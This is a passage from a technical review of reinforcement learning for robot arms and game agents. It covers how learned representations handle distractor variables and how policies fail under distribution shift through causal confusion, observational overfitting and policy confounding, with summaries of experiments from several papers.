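| No extra dimension | 121 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 98% | 90% |
| Noisy z in one room | 371 | 0.36 | 0.91 | about 90% | about 80% |
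| Controllable z | 1,331 | 0.40 | 0.65 | not reported | not reported |

The noisy room contains 25 of the maze's 121 floor cells, and the random z splits each of them into 11. An agent in that room enters new cells even if it stands still, so coverage there mostly reflects how long it stayed. The agent with RND spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the single-goal agent, and continued to do so after it had found the goal. This is good evidence that noise distracts the single-goal agent less than an agent with a novelty bonus. The difference in success was much smaller, with noise reducing success by about 8% for the single-goal agent and about 11% for the agent with RND.

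However, the noise never appeared in the goal, because z was always zero in the goal's room. The test therefore leaves out the harder case, in which the goal image contains some noise and performance depends heavily on whether the embeddings can filter it out.

The maze with a controllable z is closer to the gripper case, because the agent can move both at will. Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that the single-goal agent avoids exploring dimensions that are irrelevant to the goal, but their figures support a weaker claim. Only 121 of the 1,331 cells (9%) lie on the plane z = 0, which contains the start and the goal. At 40% coverage, the single-goal agent had visited about 532 cells. At least 411 of these, more than three quarters, were off the plane, and the agent never needed to enter them.

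By the same count, the agent with RND visited at least 744 cells off the plane, so the single-goal agent explored the extra axis less but did not ignore it. Some of its visits off the plane may have been accidental, because the standard settings begin training with 10,000 random steps and an agent with no preference about z could also drift along it. Coverage does not distinguish drift from deliberate exploration.

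It also doesn't show why the single-goal agent explored less. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest that when the network lowers the similarity of one state, it also lowers the similarity of neighbouring states, so the agent can rule out a region without visiting all of it. An agent may also cover fewer cells because it finds the goal sooner and then stops exploring, as Liu and colleagues' agents did, whereas a novelty bonus can keep drawing an agent to new cells after it has succeeded. The success rates and the time of the first success would help separate these explanations, but Bastankhah and colleagues report neither for this maze.

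The extra axis also differs from a gripper in a way that makes the test easier. The goal specifies z = 0, so an agent that reaches the right corner of the floor at z = 5 has not reached the goal state. The axis is irrelevant only in the sense that the agent never has to change z, which is already 0 at the start. A gripper, by contrast, must leave p* to fetch the block.

Finally, coverage is measured over all of training, so it may not reflect the final policy. An agent could explore z widely and still learn a policy that heads straight for the goal, or explore z little and learn a policy that gives it too much weight. A more direct test of fixation would give the goal a different z from the start, count only the position on the floor as success, and arrange the maze so that the agent has to move away from the goal's z to reach that position. Whether the final policy went to the goal's floor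 position or to its z would then show which part of the goal it had learned to pursue.

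## Which distractor variables a learned representation can discard

In the maze with a controllable extra axis, the agent received the irrelevant coordinate along with the others and had to learn to ignore it. A representation, a function that turns the agent's observations or goals into vectors, can instead be trained to discard irrelevant variables before they reach the policy.

Which variables drop out depends on what counts as relevant. One criterion is whether the agent can change a variable, and another is whether the variable can ever affect the reward. Suppose an arm has to push a block onto a mat, and the reward depends only on whether the block gets there:

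| Variable | Can the arm change it? | Can it affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Block's position | yes | yes |
| Gripper's position during the task | yes | yes |
| Gripper's position at the end | yes | no |
| People walking past | no | no |
| Mat's position | no | yes |
| Lamp that takes a random colour when the arm presses a switch | partly | no |

Researchers have also used temporal distance and learning progress to decide what an agent should attend to.

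### Variables the agent can control

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, define an agent's sphere of influence as the set of observed variables that its actions can affect. Variable oᵢ belongs to it if, for some part of the action, some value u and some delay h of at least one step,

P(oᵢ at time t + h | do(a = u)) ≠ P(oᵢ at time t + h)

The notation do(a = u) means that someone sets the action to u, whatever the agent would have chosen. Watching the agent choose u is not enough to tell whether the action affects the variable, because a hidden cause could affect both the agent's choice and the variable.

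Suppose a vibration C affects both an arm's motor commands and a sensor that has nothing to do with the task. The command and the sensor reading each equal C plus a little noise. The arm's joint responds to the command, but with a lot of noise. If C and the joint's noise have a standard deviation of 1 and the other two noise terms have 0.1, the command has a correlation of 0.99 with the useless sensor and only 0.71 with the joint. A filter based on correlation would rank the sensor above the joint. Randomising the commands removes their correlation with the sensor, but the joint still responds to them.

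Liu and colleagues' method, interventional boundary discovery (IBD), compares two sets of 80 trajectories, each 200 steps long. A simple policy chooses wave-like actions in one set, and every action in the other is uniformly random. IBD measures how much each variable changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps, and keeps the variable if this change differs significantly between the sets after correcting for the number of tests. The agent then trains only on the variables IBD keeps.

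They tested IBD on six simulated control tasks, adding 6, 50 or 100 distractors to the observations. Some distractors drifted or oscillated. Others matched the scale, variance and rhythm of real joint signals, or rose over the episode as a reward typically does. None of them responded to the agent's actions. The table gives average returns over five runs with 50 distractors, for a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and two running and walking robots.

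| Variables the agent received | Reacher | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 113 | 902 |
| Those most informative about the actions | 12 | 38 | 129 |
| Those chosen by IBD | 929 | 479 | 792 |
| Only the real ones | 925 | 472 | 785 |

The walker has 24 real variables. Without IBD, it coped with 50 distractors, but with 100 its return fell to 414, compared with 842 with IBD. Reacher has only six real variables, so 50 distractors were too many.

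A stronger competing method trained a network to infer the action from observations three steps apart, then kept the variables the network relied on most. On Reacher, it chose four real variables and two distractors, and the return was 28. Liu and colleagues blame the distractors. But the method could select only six variables, so it also left out two real ones, and their absence could have done just as much harm.

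Another version of the vibration example added a hidden process that influenced both the actions and 12 extra distractors. Each filter received a score from 0 to 1, which dropped if it kept distractors or missed real variables. The filter based on information about the actions scored 0.92 without the hidden process and 0.40 with it, while IBD scored about 0.95.

IBD can still drop variables that matter. Because it measures movement, it found at most 7% of the variables that Liu and colleagues designed to shift in average level without moving more from step to step. With an added test of the averages, it found all of them. A block could be harder to detect if an arm moving at random almost never touches it. The block would stay still in both sets of trajectories, so IBD would classify it as beyond the arm's influence, and the filter would remove it and keep the gripper. Most of the test tasks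 involve only a robot's own body, so they provide little evidence about this case.

Any filter based on controllability also drops the mat's position, because the arm can't move the mat, even though that position determines where the block should go. The filter would keep the mat's position relative to the gripper, since that changes whenever the gripper moves. It always keeps the gripper's own position. Applied to a full-state goal, such a filter would remove the people walking past but leave both p* and b*, so the arm would still earn distance-based reward for parking.

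### Controllability from camera images

In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) apply the same criterion to camera images, where the variables are not already separated. They assume that the image depends on both a controllable part of the world, which responds to actions, and an uncontrollable part, which changes on its own. This set-up is called an exogenous block Markov decision process.

The world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change, encodes each image as 128 numbers for the controllable part and 64 for the rest. During training, two other networks predict the agent's action, one from the change in the 128 numbers and the other from the change in the 64. Training adjusts the encoding to make the first network more accurate and the second less accurate, which pushes information about the agent's actions into the 128 numbers and out of the 64. A planner then searches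 for actions that bring the 128 numbers close to those of a goal image.

With two coloured rectangles moving along the edges of the image, this model succeeded on 48% of Reacher attempts, compared with 10% and 7% for two similar models without the split. On the block-pushing task PushT with 64 rectangles, the model with the split succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 27% for the better of the other two.

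Without distractors, the split hurt performance. Success was 61% on Reacher and 78% on PushT, compared with 86% and 96% for the best model without the split. PushT success was higher with two rectangles (87%) than with none. Byrd and colleagues suspect that when the picture contained nothing uncontrollable, training filled the 64 discarded numbers with useful information. This fits their finding that they could read the block's position from the controllable numbers more accurately after training with rectangles. So a filter based on controllability may discard some information about the block's position even when the agent can move the block.

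The OGBench cube task was a poor test of perception. Success stayed the same even when Byrd and colleagues moved the camera so that the robot was out of view. The planner in that task commands the end-effector directly, so it needs the goal's position but not the arm's. They therefore added a task with joint commands, which require the arm's pose. With 16 rectangles and a tolerance of 3 cm, the split raised success from 38% to 53%. But each episode began with the cube already in the gripper, so the two moved together, and the result can't show which one the model was tracking.

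Byrd and colleagues also assume that the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable part. A person working next to the robot could break this assumption. The method would also work less well if something blocked the camera's view of the task.

### Temporal distance as a description of the goal

Park and colleagues replace a goal with the list of its temporal distances from every state. Written as a function, the dual goal representation of g is

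φ(g) = (s ↦ d(s, g))

In the example of a gripper and a block on a line, the goal puts the gripper at −3 and the block at 6. With the block at 6 and the gripper at 0, the goal is three moves away. With the gripper at −3 and the block at 4, it is 18 moves away. The squared distances to the goal are 9 and 4, so they wrongly rank the second state as closer.

Park and colleagues prove two theorems about this representation. The first, sufficiency, is that φ(g) contains everything an optimal policy needs to know about the goal. In the proof, the agent looks up d(s′, g) for each state s′ that could follow an action, and chooses the action with the highest expected γ^d(s′, g). With a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, γ^d(s′, g) is the optimal value of s′, so this choice is optimal.

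Under the second, noise invariance, two goal images of the same underlying state have the same representation. This holds when each image corresponds to exactly one underlying state and the reward depends only on whether the underlying states match. Any behaviour then earns the same reward for both goal images, so the distance from any given state is the same for both.

The theorem depends mostly on its assumption about the reward, which already makes the noise irrelevant. But Park and colleagues' practical algorithm uses a reward that compares whole observations, so two images of the same scene with different backgrounds count as different goals. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned representation will treat those images alike.

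Neither theorem allows the representation to drop the gripper's position. Suppose the block is already at b* and the gripper is in the middle of the table. Two goals both have the block at b*, but the gripper is at the left end of the table in one and at the right end in the other. If a representation gave both goals the same vector, the policy would behave the same way for both and fail at least one. Any representation that is sufficient for every full-state goal must therefore keep the gripper's position.

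The representation can discard the gripper's position only if the definition of success changes. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever m(s) = m(g), where the goal map m returns only the block's position. The distance is then the number of steps until the block is at b*, wherever the gripper ends up. The two goals now have identical lists and both proofs still hold, but the gripper is irrelevant only because the goal map leaves out its position.

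### Results with dual goal representations

In practice nobody can list the distances from every state. Park and colleagues train a value function of the form V(s, g) = ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) on recorded data. They then train a separate policy that receives the full state and, as its goal, φ(g), which is usually 256 numbers. The table compares this policy's success rates on OGBench with those of a policy that receives the original goal, averaged over eight runs with one learning algorithm.

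| Task | Original goal | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|
| One cube | 52% | 89% |
| Two cubes | 35% | 60% |
| Drawer, window, buttons and a block | 46% | 72% |
| Four-legged robot dribbling a ball | 47% | 31% |
| Average of 13 tasks | 34% | 41% |

With two other learning algorithms, the two-cube score also rose (from 11% to 24% and from 3% to 5%), while the dribbling score hardly changed. Park and colleagues don't explain the loss on dribbling. φ(g) may have represented the robot's position better than the ball's, but they didn't test this.

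Errors in the gripper's position add little to temporal distance, because the arm can correct them in a few steps. This explains the gains on OGBench, which scores only the cubes, better than the idea that the representation learned to discard the arm. The exact version cannot discard the arm, and Park and colleagues did not measure how much the learned version retains about the gripper.

An experiment with the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, supports this explanation. Park and colleagues computed the exact distances between boards and described each board by its distances from 64 random boards. Every board still had a unique description, so the representation discarded no information, but the agent learned faster and solved more puzzles. Rearranging the information in a goal can therefore help even when all of it is relevant.

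They also tested noise by adding random errors to the goals at test time in three tasks. Agents using the dual representation performed better than agents using the original goals. But a goal with a slightly shifted cube describes a different state, not another view of the same state, so the test measures tolerance of inaccurate goals more than the ability to ignore an irrelevant variable.

### Variables that affect the reward

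Bisimulation groups states by their consequences. Two states belong to the same group if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. The coarsest such grouping keeps all the information that could ever affect the reward and discards the rest.

If the reward depends only on the block, this criterion correctly keeps the gripper's current position and discards its goal position, p*. States with the gripper on opposite sides of the block belong to different groups, because the same movement pushes the block in one and misses it in the other. Goals that differ only in p* are equivalent, because they always bring the same rewards. With the reward −‖s − g‖, however, p* affects the reward, so even a perfect bisimulation keeps it.

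*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents VIBES, a method that approximates such a grouping from images. VIBES compresses the history of images and actions into a vector that must predict the reward, and must predict the next vector as accurately as a rival network given the whole history. A vector that recorded the entire history would also meet both conditions, so they don't remove distractors on their own. The method encourages discarding distractors by limiting the vector's capacity, with a fixed length and a little added noise.

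Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks with background videos, colour changes and camera movement. Its average return was 701, compared with 599 for the best earlier method. The largest gap was on Reacher, where VIBES scored 930 and the best earlier method 598. Reacher's target appears in a random place each episode and, like the mat, is unaffected by the agent's actions. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods under-represent the target, even though it determines the reward, because they emphasise what the agent's actions influence.

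This is plausible, but they did not check whether the other methods had lost the target. A version of VIBES that reconstructed the image scored only 360 on Reacher. Image reconstruction is not biased towards what the agent controls, so the target may also have been lost because it is small compared with the moving background.

In another experiment, a robot arm lifted a cube in front of randomly chosen indoor scenes. For each image, Freed and colleagues found the five images from other episodes with the most similar vectors. With VIBES, 8% of these had the same background as the original image, compared with 41% for DreamerV3, a widely used world model that reconstructs images. Chance would give about 1%. In the examples they show, VIBES's matches shared the positions of the gripper and cube. The two methods' returns did not differ significantly, but VIBES used about a third as many parameters,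 so the benefit of removing the background here was mostly that a smaller network was enough.

### When the task changes what is relevant

VIBES learns a representation for one reward and must relearn it when the reward changes. A goal-conditioned agent has a different reward for every goal. If some goals concern the block and others concern the gripper, a single representation must keep information about both, unless it also depends on the current goal.

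*World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the representation depend on a written description of the task, so the same object can be the target in one task and a distractor in another. The distractors, which looked and moved like the real target, were extra agents in a navigation task, extra T-shaped blocks in PushT, and whole extra scenes, each with an arm and a cube, in the OGBench cube task.

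With eight such distractors, their model kept on average 83.8% of its success rate without distractors. Other world models kept 42.0%, even though they had trained with the same number of distractors. Training with distractors was therefore not enough for those models to learn which object mattered.

The image encoder in Shen and colleagues' model also learned from pairs of cluttered and clean images, so the training data already showed what to remove. In the cube task, the description selected a scene that contained both an arm and a cube, so the experiment could not show whether the model would separate a cube from the gripper that moves it.

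### Goals on which the agent can improve

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, leave the observations alone and change which goals the agent practises. Their simulated arm had four types of goal: reaching a point with its gripper, pushing a cube, picking up and placing a cube, and stacking one cube on another. The agent regularly tested itself on each type. Its learning progress, LP, was its success rate over the most recent tests minus its success rate over the same number of tests before them. It then chose goal type i with probability

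pᵢ = ε/N + (1 − ε)|LPᵢ| / Σⱼ|LPⱼ|

where N is the number of types and ε is the share of practice that it chose at random.

Colas and colleagues added zero, four or seven distractor goal types to the four achievable ones, each involving pushing a cube that moved at random out of the arm's reach. An agent that chooses uniformly among goal types would spend 4/8 (50%) of its practice on achievable goals with four distractor types, and 4/11 (36%) with seven. Colas and colleagues expected its learning to slow in the same proportion, so that it would need 2 or 2.75 times as many episodes. This slowdown is predicted from the number of goal types, not measured, and the prediction does not account for anything the arm learns from attempting impossible goals or for the difficulty of the extra inputs.

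Over ten runs per condition, the advantage of choosing goals by learning progress grew with the number of distractors, because the agent practised the distractors less than it would under uniform choice. For example, if the impossible goals show no progress and ε is 0.2, the formula gives about 13% of practice on seven distractor types, compared with 64% under uniform choice.

This criterion does not immediately distinguish an impossible goal from one that is too hard for now. In one run, the agent made little progress on picking up and stacking until about 35,000 episodes had passed. The random share of practice matters because it lets the agent notice when a goal becomes learnable.

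Learning progress can also shift the agent's practice away from its gripper, which controllability cannot do. In the same run, the agent mastered reaching after about 10,000 episodes. Its progress on reaching then stayed low, so it practised pushing instead. But this worked because the designers had made reaching a separate type of goal. With full-state goals, the agent would have a single success rate for gripper and block together, and could not shift its practice from one to the other.

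### Noise that the agent can trigger

The lamp in the opening example is harder to classify because the arm controls when the colour changes but not which colour comes next. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) uses several distractors of this kind. In three grid-world tasks, an otherwise useless "drop" action gives the floor or an orb new random colours. In a maze, the walls change colour when one part of the action has a large enough value. In a puzzle similar to Lights Out, pressing the centre button recolours the robot.

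IBD's definition and its test might classify such a variable differently. If the colour starts out random, it is just as random after the agent triggers a change, so the action does not alter its distribution and the colour falls outside the sphere of influence. But the test measures how much a variable moves, and the colour changes more often under a policy that triggers it more. IBD would therefore probably keep the colour, though Liu and colleagues did not try this kind of distractor.

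Joseph and colleagues compared seven ways of rewarding an agent for exploring. The agents received no task reward, and in the grid worlds the researchers measured how often they happened to complete the task. Some methods reward prediction errors or unfamiliar observations, so an agent can keep earning rewards indefinitely by triggering new colours. One such method, ICM, filters out whatever the agent's actions do not affect, but it does not filter out these colours because the agent triggers them.

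Two methods instead reward disagreement between five predictive models, as LEXA's explorer does. With enough data on a random colour, all five models learn to predict the same average. Their predictions are still wrong each time, but they no longer differ, so the reward fades. Only these two methods kept succeeding on the noisy grid worlds. The other five methods, including ICM and one that multiplied disagreement by a novelty bonus, fell to almost no successes.

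The results on the puzzle were less tidy. Several methods kept most of their performance, and the combined method did better with the noise than without it. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation. Part of the reason may be that the trigger, pressing the centre button, is also a useful move because it changes the lights, so even a distracted agent makes some progress.

Disagreement keeps the agent from seeking out the noise, but it doesn't remove the noise from the representation. The world model in these experiments still learned to reconstruct the coloured images. The colour could still distract a goal-conditioned agent if it appears in the goal. Suppose a goal image shows the lamp in one of ten equally likely colours. An agent rewarded for matching the full state has a reason to keep pressing the switch until the colour matches, which takes ten presses on average, while an agent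 rewarded only for the block has no reason to match the colour.

### The distractors nobody has tested

Most of these experiments use distractors the agent cannot influence, such as moving backgrounds, signals that imitate real sensors and cubes out of reach. There is less evidence on objects that look like the target and noise the agent can trigger. All of it comes from simulation.

None of the experiments isolates the effect of a gripper position that is part of the goal but doesn't count towards the task. Park and colleagues' cube tasks come closest, because the original goals include the arm's pose but the score doesn't depend on it. A direct test would change only p* in the goal and measure how much φ(g) changes, then do the same with b*. Object masks leave the gripper out of the goal only because a person has already chosen the object.

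## Policies that rely on robot position, and what happens when it shifts

A policy controlling a robot arm needs the gripper's position, so a good representation has to keep it. The policy may then wrongly use that position as a stand-in for the block's. Nobody will notice as long as the two positions keep the relationship they had in training.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a robot arm has to reach a block that lies to the left or right of the middle of a table. The gripper starts near the middle, but the person setting up the training episodes always leaves it slightly towards the block's side. The table lists positions in centimetres from the middle, with negative numbers on the left.

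| Episode | Gripper | Block | Correct first move | Rule 1: go to the gripper's side | Rule 2: go to the block's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | −5 | −30 | left | left | left |
| Training | −3 | −22 | left | left | left |
| Training | +4 | +24 | right | right | right |
| Training | +5 | +30 | right | right | right |
| Test | −5 | +30 | right | left | right |

Both rules choose correctly in every training episode, so any number of further episodes of the same kind would not distinguish them. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that many policies may fit what an agent has observed, but few may capture how the environment works.

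A policy can also mix the two rules. Write −1 for left and +1 for right, let b be the block's side and g the gripper's side, and suppose the arm moves right whenever

αb + (1 − α)g

is positive. In training, b and g are equal, so the sum equals b whatever α is. In the test episode it equals 2α − 1, so the arm goes the right way only if α is above 0.5.

Since every α from 0 to 1 fits the data, α depends on which signal is easier to learn. If a linear model's two weights start at zero and the gripper's signal is twice as large as the block's, the gripper's weight grows twice as fast, because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. That weight also multiplies an input twice as large, so the gripper ends up with four times the block's influence. α is then 0.2, and the arm fails the test.

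Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same problem in a standard control task. Their agent observed 100 useful numbers and 1,000 misleading ones, which also described the state but in a way that changed from level to level. On a single level, many ways of combining the two sets were optimal. For a one-step version of the task, they proved that gradient descent does not remove the policy's dependence on the misleading numbers. Adding linear layers to the policy network reduced the loss of performance on new levels, even though such layers don't expand the set of policies the network can represent. So the choice of network also affects which features the policy uses.

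On a real robot, the gripper's position is usually the easier feature. The joint sensors supply it as a few precise numbers, while the network has to work out the block's position from thousands of pixels.

### New values and new combinations

A feature can shift in its range or in its correlation with the goal. The range shifts when the feature takes values that never occurred in training, for example when someone lowers the table and the gripper has to work at new heights. The correlation shifts when every value is familiar but the combination is new. In the test episode above, the gripper was at −5 and the block at +30. Both positions had occurred in training, but never at the same time.

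If a shift in the robot's position gives the network values unlike those in training, it has to extrapolate, and the arm may not do anything sensible. But when the values are familiar and only their combination is new, the policy can still move the arm smoothly while following the wrong cue, so that it reaches for the empty side of the table.

### Removing the robot's sense of its own pose

Proprioception is a robot's sense of its own pose, such as its joint angles and the position of its end-effector. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) used real robots to compare policies that received only camera images with policies that also received proprioceptive readings. Both kinds learned to reproduce the actions of people who steered the robots through each task by remote control.

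Three of the tasks were putting a pen in a holder, taking a bottle off a step and putting a lid on a cup. Each had 300 demonstrations, all at a table height of 80 cm with the objects in a narrow range of positions. The tests set the table to 72 or 90 cm, or moved the target object sideways by 5 or 10 cm. Two harder tasks, folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator, were tested only with the sideways shift.

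Removing proprioception raised average success from 0% to 85% when the height changed, and from 6% to 64% when the horizontal position changed. Policies with and without proprioception both succeeded every time on the three table tasks under training conditions, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the difference.

The pen task shows where the fault lay. Each cell gives successes out of 30 trials.

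| What the policy received | 80 cm (as in training) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and proprioception | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the readings shifted by hand to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The same, trained with random errors of up to 5 cm in the height reading | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, from wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row is the most informative because the shift corrected only the proprioceptive input, yet success returned completely. The policy could evidently handle the new camera views, and the absolute height reading caused the failures.

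This is mainly a shift in range, since the demonstrations contained only one table height, but the correlation between gripper height and distance from the pen also changed. At 72 cm, the gripper has to go lower than in the demonstrations. At 90 cm, it grasps at a height it may have passed through many times while descending to the demonstration table, so the height reading may be familiar, but it now corresponds to a different distance from the pen.

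Removing proprioception helped only when the policy output relative movements of the end-effector, such as "5 cm down from here". When it output absolute positions or joint angles, it failed every shifted trial of the pen task even without proprioception. An absolute command sends the hand back to the old height. Relative joint commands fail because the same change in joint angles moves the hand differently depending on the arm's posture.

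The cameras also had to show everything relevant to the task. With only an overhead camera, the pen policy succeeded in 22% of trials at new heights and 13% at new horizontal positions. Adding two wide-angle wrist cameras raised these rates to 98% and 58%. When Zhao and colleagues then removed the overhead camera, success reached 100% on both tests. They suggest that the overhead picture changes when the objects move, while a wrist camera moves with the hand and can keep providing familiar views. A camera can therefore make a policy depend on particular positions, much as a joint sensor can.

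Even without proprioception, the wrist cameras show where the gripper is relative to the objects. The policies lost direct access only to the gripper's absolute position, which these tasks didn't require. But policies that rely on images alone can be sensitive to a new background.

### A humanoid that reaches with the wrong hand

Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, found a case that closely resembles the example of the two rules. A simulated two-armed humanoid had to pick up an apple with either hand and put it on a plate. In the first set of demonstrations, the robot started in one pose when the apple was on the left and another when it was on the right, though both poses also occurred with the apple in the centre. Policies trained on these demonstrations tended to choose a hand based on the starting pose instead of the apple's position.

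To measure the preference, Jung and Park added up how much movement the policy commanded on the right side of the body, A_R, and on the left, A_L, early in each episode:

H = (A_R − A_L) / (A_R + A_L)

They averaged H separately over episodes with the apple on the left and on the right. The midpoint of the two averages is the bias, which is the same wherever the apple is, and half the difference is the response to the apple. If H averages −0.4 for apples on the left and +0.4 for apples on the right, the bias is 0 and the response is 0.4. If it averages +0.3 for both, the bias is 0.3 and the response is 0, so the policy's choice of hand doesn't respond to the apple.

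One starting pose produced a strong bias to the right and little response to the apple, with the robot reaching with its right hand in 7 of 8 attempts. Jung and Park then set two right-arm joints to their angles from a similar pose that did not produce the bias, and the robot used its right hand in 0 of 4 attempts. Giving the second pose the first pose's angles for those joints raised right-handed attempts from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7. Swapping the angles of two other joints did not remove the preference in the first pose (9 of 9 attempts were right-handed) or create it in the second (0 of 12).

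The swaps show that the arm's starting configuration can change which hand the policy uses, but not which input is responsible, because moving the joints also changes the camera images. With the apple on the left, blanking out the right wrist camera reduced right-handed attempts from 97% to 41%. The control is also imperfect, because its two joints differed much less between the poses, so swapping them changed the arm's configuration less.

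The remedy was a new set of demonstrations with eight starting poses, each paired equally often with an apple on the left and on the right. The new set had 304 episodes, compared with 306 in the old one. Over six test poses, average success rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy with only a head-height view and from 14.2% to 72.5% for one that also had wrist cameras.

This remedy both widened the range of poses and broke their correlation with the apple's side, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. A further test suggests that range matters apart from the correlation. One pose still had a success rate of only 30%, and adding demonstrations from two nearby poses raised it to 75%. The bias also remained in the troublesome pose, where the retrained policy with wrist cameras still reached across with the wrong hand 33% of the time. The study covers one task and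 one robot, and some of the swap tests had very few trials.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Both robot studies concern imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded actions without testing what other actions would achieve. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions itself, but it can still learn misleading correlations, as the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. If the items that people click in a recommendation system always come with clickbait wording, an agent rewarded for clicks can learn to choose items by that wording.

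The arm in the first table has the same problem. It can try both moves any number of times, but it can't change where the gripper started in relation to the block, so both rules earn the same reward. Underdetermination therefore carries over to reinforcement learning, but the success rates don't, because they depend on the demonstrations and pretrained models the researchers used. Unlike copying, exploration can also help by taking the agent into states where the features are no longer correlated.

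### Causal confusion

Causal confusion means relying on a feature that accompanies the right action but doesn't make it right. Ding, Shi and colleagues tested for it in *Seeing is not Believing* (2023), using simulated robot arms. They trained agents with soft actor-critic while two features always went together, then changed the pairing. In the lifting task, for example, the cube was green on the left of the table and red on the right during training, and they swapped the colours for the test. A score of 1.00 equals soft actor-critic's performance under training conditions.

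| Task | Features paired in training | Soft actor-critic after the change | Ding and colleagues' method after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | cube's colour and side | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Stack a cube on a plate | cube's side and plate's side | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Wipe a table | shape of the dirt and side of a cube | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Open a door | door's distance and handle's height | 0.08 | 0.61 |

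These are shifts in correlation, since each colour and side had occurred in training. The method diversifies the training data by replacing the value of one variable in a recorded state with its value from another recorded state.

The same experiments show that an agent robust to one kind of disturbance may not be robust to another. Two methods that prepare agents for small random errors in the state scored 0.31 and 0.51 on the changed lifting task, while ordinary soft actor-critic scored 0.58. Ding and colleagues' method coped well with the new pairing and with weak noise, but under strong noise it did no better than soft actor-critic (0.44 against 0.46).

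Different failures can produce the same low score. In the stacking task, the arm might have carried the cube neatly to the side where the plate used to be, or it might never have gripped the cube.

The wrong cue is easier to identify in the video game Pong, where an agent moves a paddle to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) noticed that the opponent's paddle follows the ball, with a correlation above 99% between their vertical positions. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Agents trained without information about the opponent played well whether or not it was visible.

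This comparison matches a test proposed in *ReCCoVER* (2022), which diagnoses causal confusion when a policy fails in an altered environment but a policy that cannot use the suspect feature succeeds there. The comparison shows that the altered game was not simply too hard. The agents may again have relied on the cue that was easier to learn, because the ball flickers on the screen and the paddle is steadier. Maps of which parts of the image mattered to the agents did not reveal the problem, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

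Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found similar failures beyond Pong in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. Every kind did worse overall, even though most variations made the game easier or left its difficulty unchanged. In one version of Pong, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so its position no longer tracks the ball's.

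The Pong failure is better evidence that the agent relied on a wrong cue than that it learned a wrong goal, because an agent that plays no better than chance once the opponent is hidden is hardly pursuing anything competently. Delfosse and colleagues instead describe the failure as pursuit of a side-goal.

### Overfitting to signs of progress

Observational overfitting occurs when an agent relies on parts of the observation that have no effect on the task but happen to track its progress. Song and colleagues found an example in the game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward depends on how far the character moves to the right. The on-screen timer advances as the character does, so an agent that always plays a level the same way can use the time to tell what comes next.

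Agents were trained on 47 game levels until their reward reached about 5,000. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, reached the same reward. When the scoreboard was covered during training, average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The spread between runs was about 40, so the improvement is probably real, but it is only about 10%. The agents also seemed to use clouds and other scenery, which scroll past as the character advances.

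If a robot arm always follows the same path, its joint angles could work like the timer. The policy could use them to track how far the movement has got and choose its next action without any information about the block.

### Habits that create their own correlations

An agent can also produce the misleading correlation itself. Suppose an arm has learned to grasp so reliably that whenever its gripper is halfway to the target, the block is in it. The policy's actions no longer need to depend on whether the block is there, and further training may remove that dependence. If it does, and the block later slips out, the arm moves its empty gripper to the target. In the CoinRun experiments, by contrast, the designers created the correlation by putting the coin in the same place in every training level.

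Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, named this effect policy confounding and demonstrated it in a small maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals to reach. It gets +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 per step. The signal then disappears, but the agent can remember it. Once the agent always takes the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, its location alone reveals the correct goal.

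An agent that follows its usual path always gets a reward of +1 at the green goal, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone instead puts the agent at the green goal, written do(location = green goal) in do-notation, the reward can be +1 or −1, because the signal might have been purple.

To test this, Suau and colleagues added ice that makes the agent slip from one path to the other. A policy that uses only the agent's location then heads for the wrong goal. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from its latest behaviour, at first improved in the maze both with and without ice. As they settled into fixed paths, their average return over ten runs fell in the icy maze.

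They also changed the remembered signal and measured how much the policy's output changed. Near the goals, the signal strongly influenced the output after 10,000 training steps but had almost no effect after 100,000. The agents had therefore learned to use the signal and then stopped using it, which ordinary training rewards would not have shown.

The two robot studies could not have found this cause of failure. *Breaking Habits* (2025) points out that research on misleading correlations in imitation learning deals with cases where the agent plays no part in creating them. Related failures do occur in simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning. The paper cites earlier work in which well-trained agents performed badly when they started from body postures that their own policies would not have produced.

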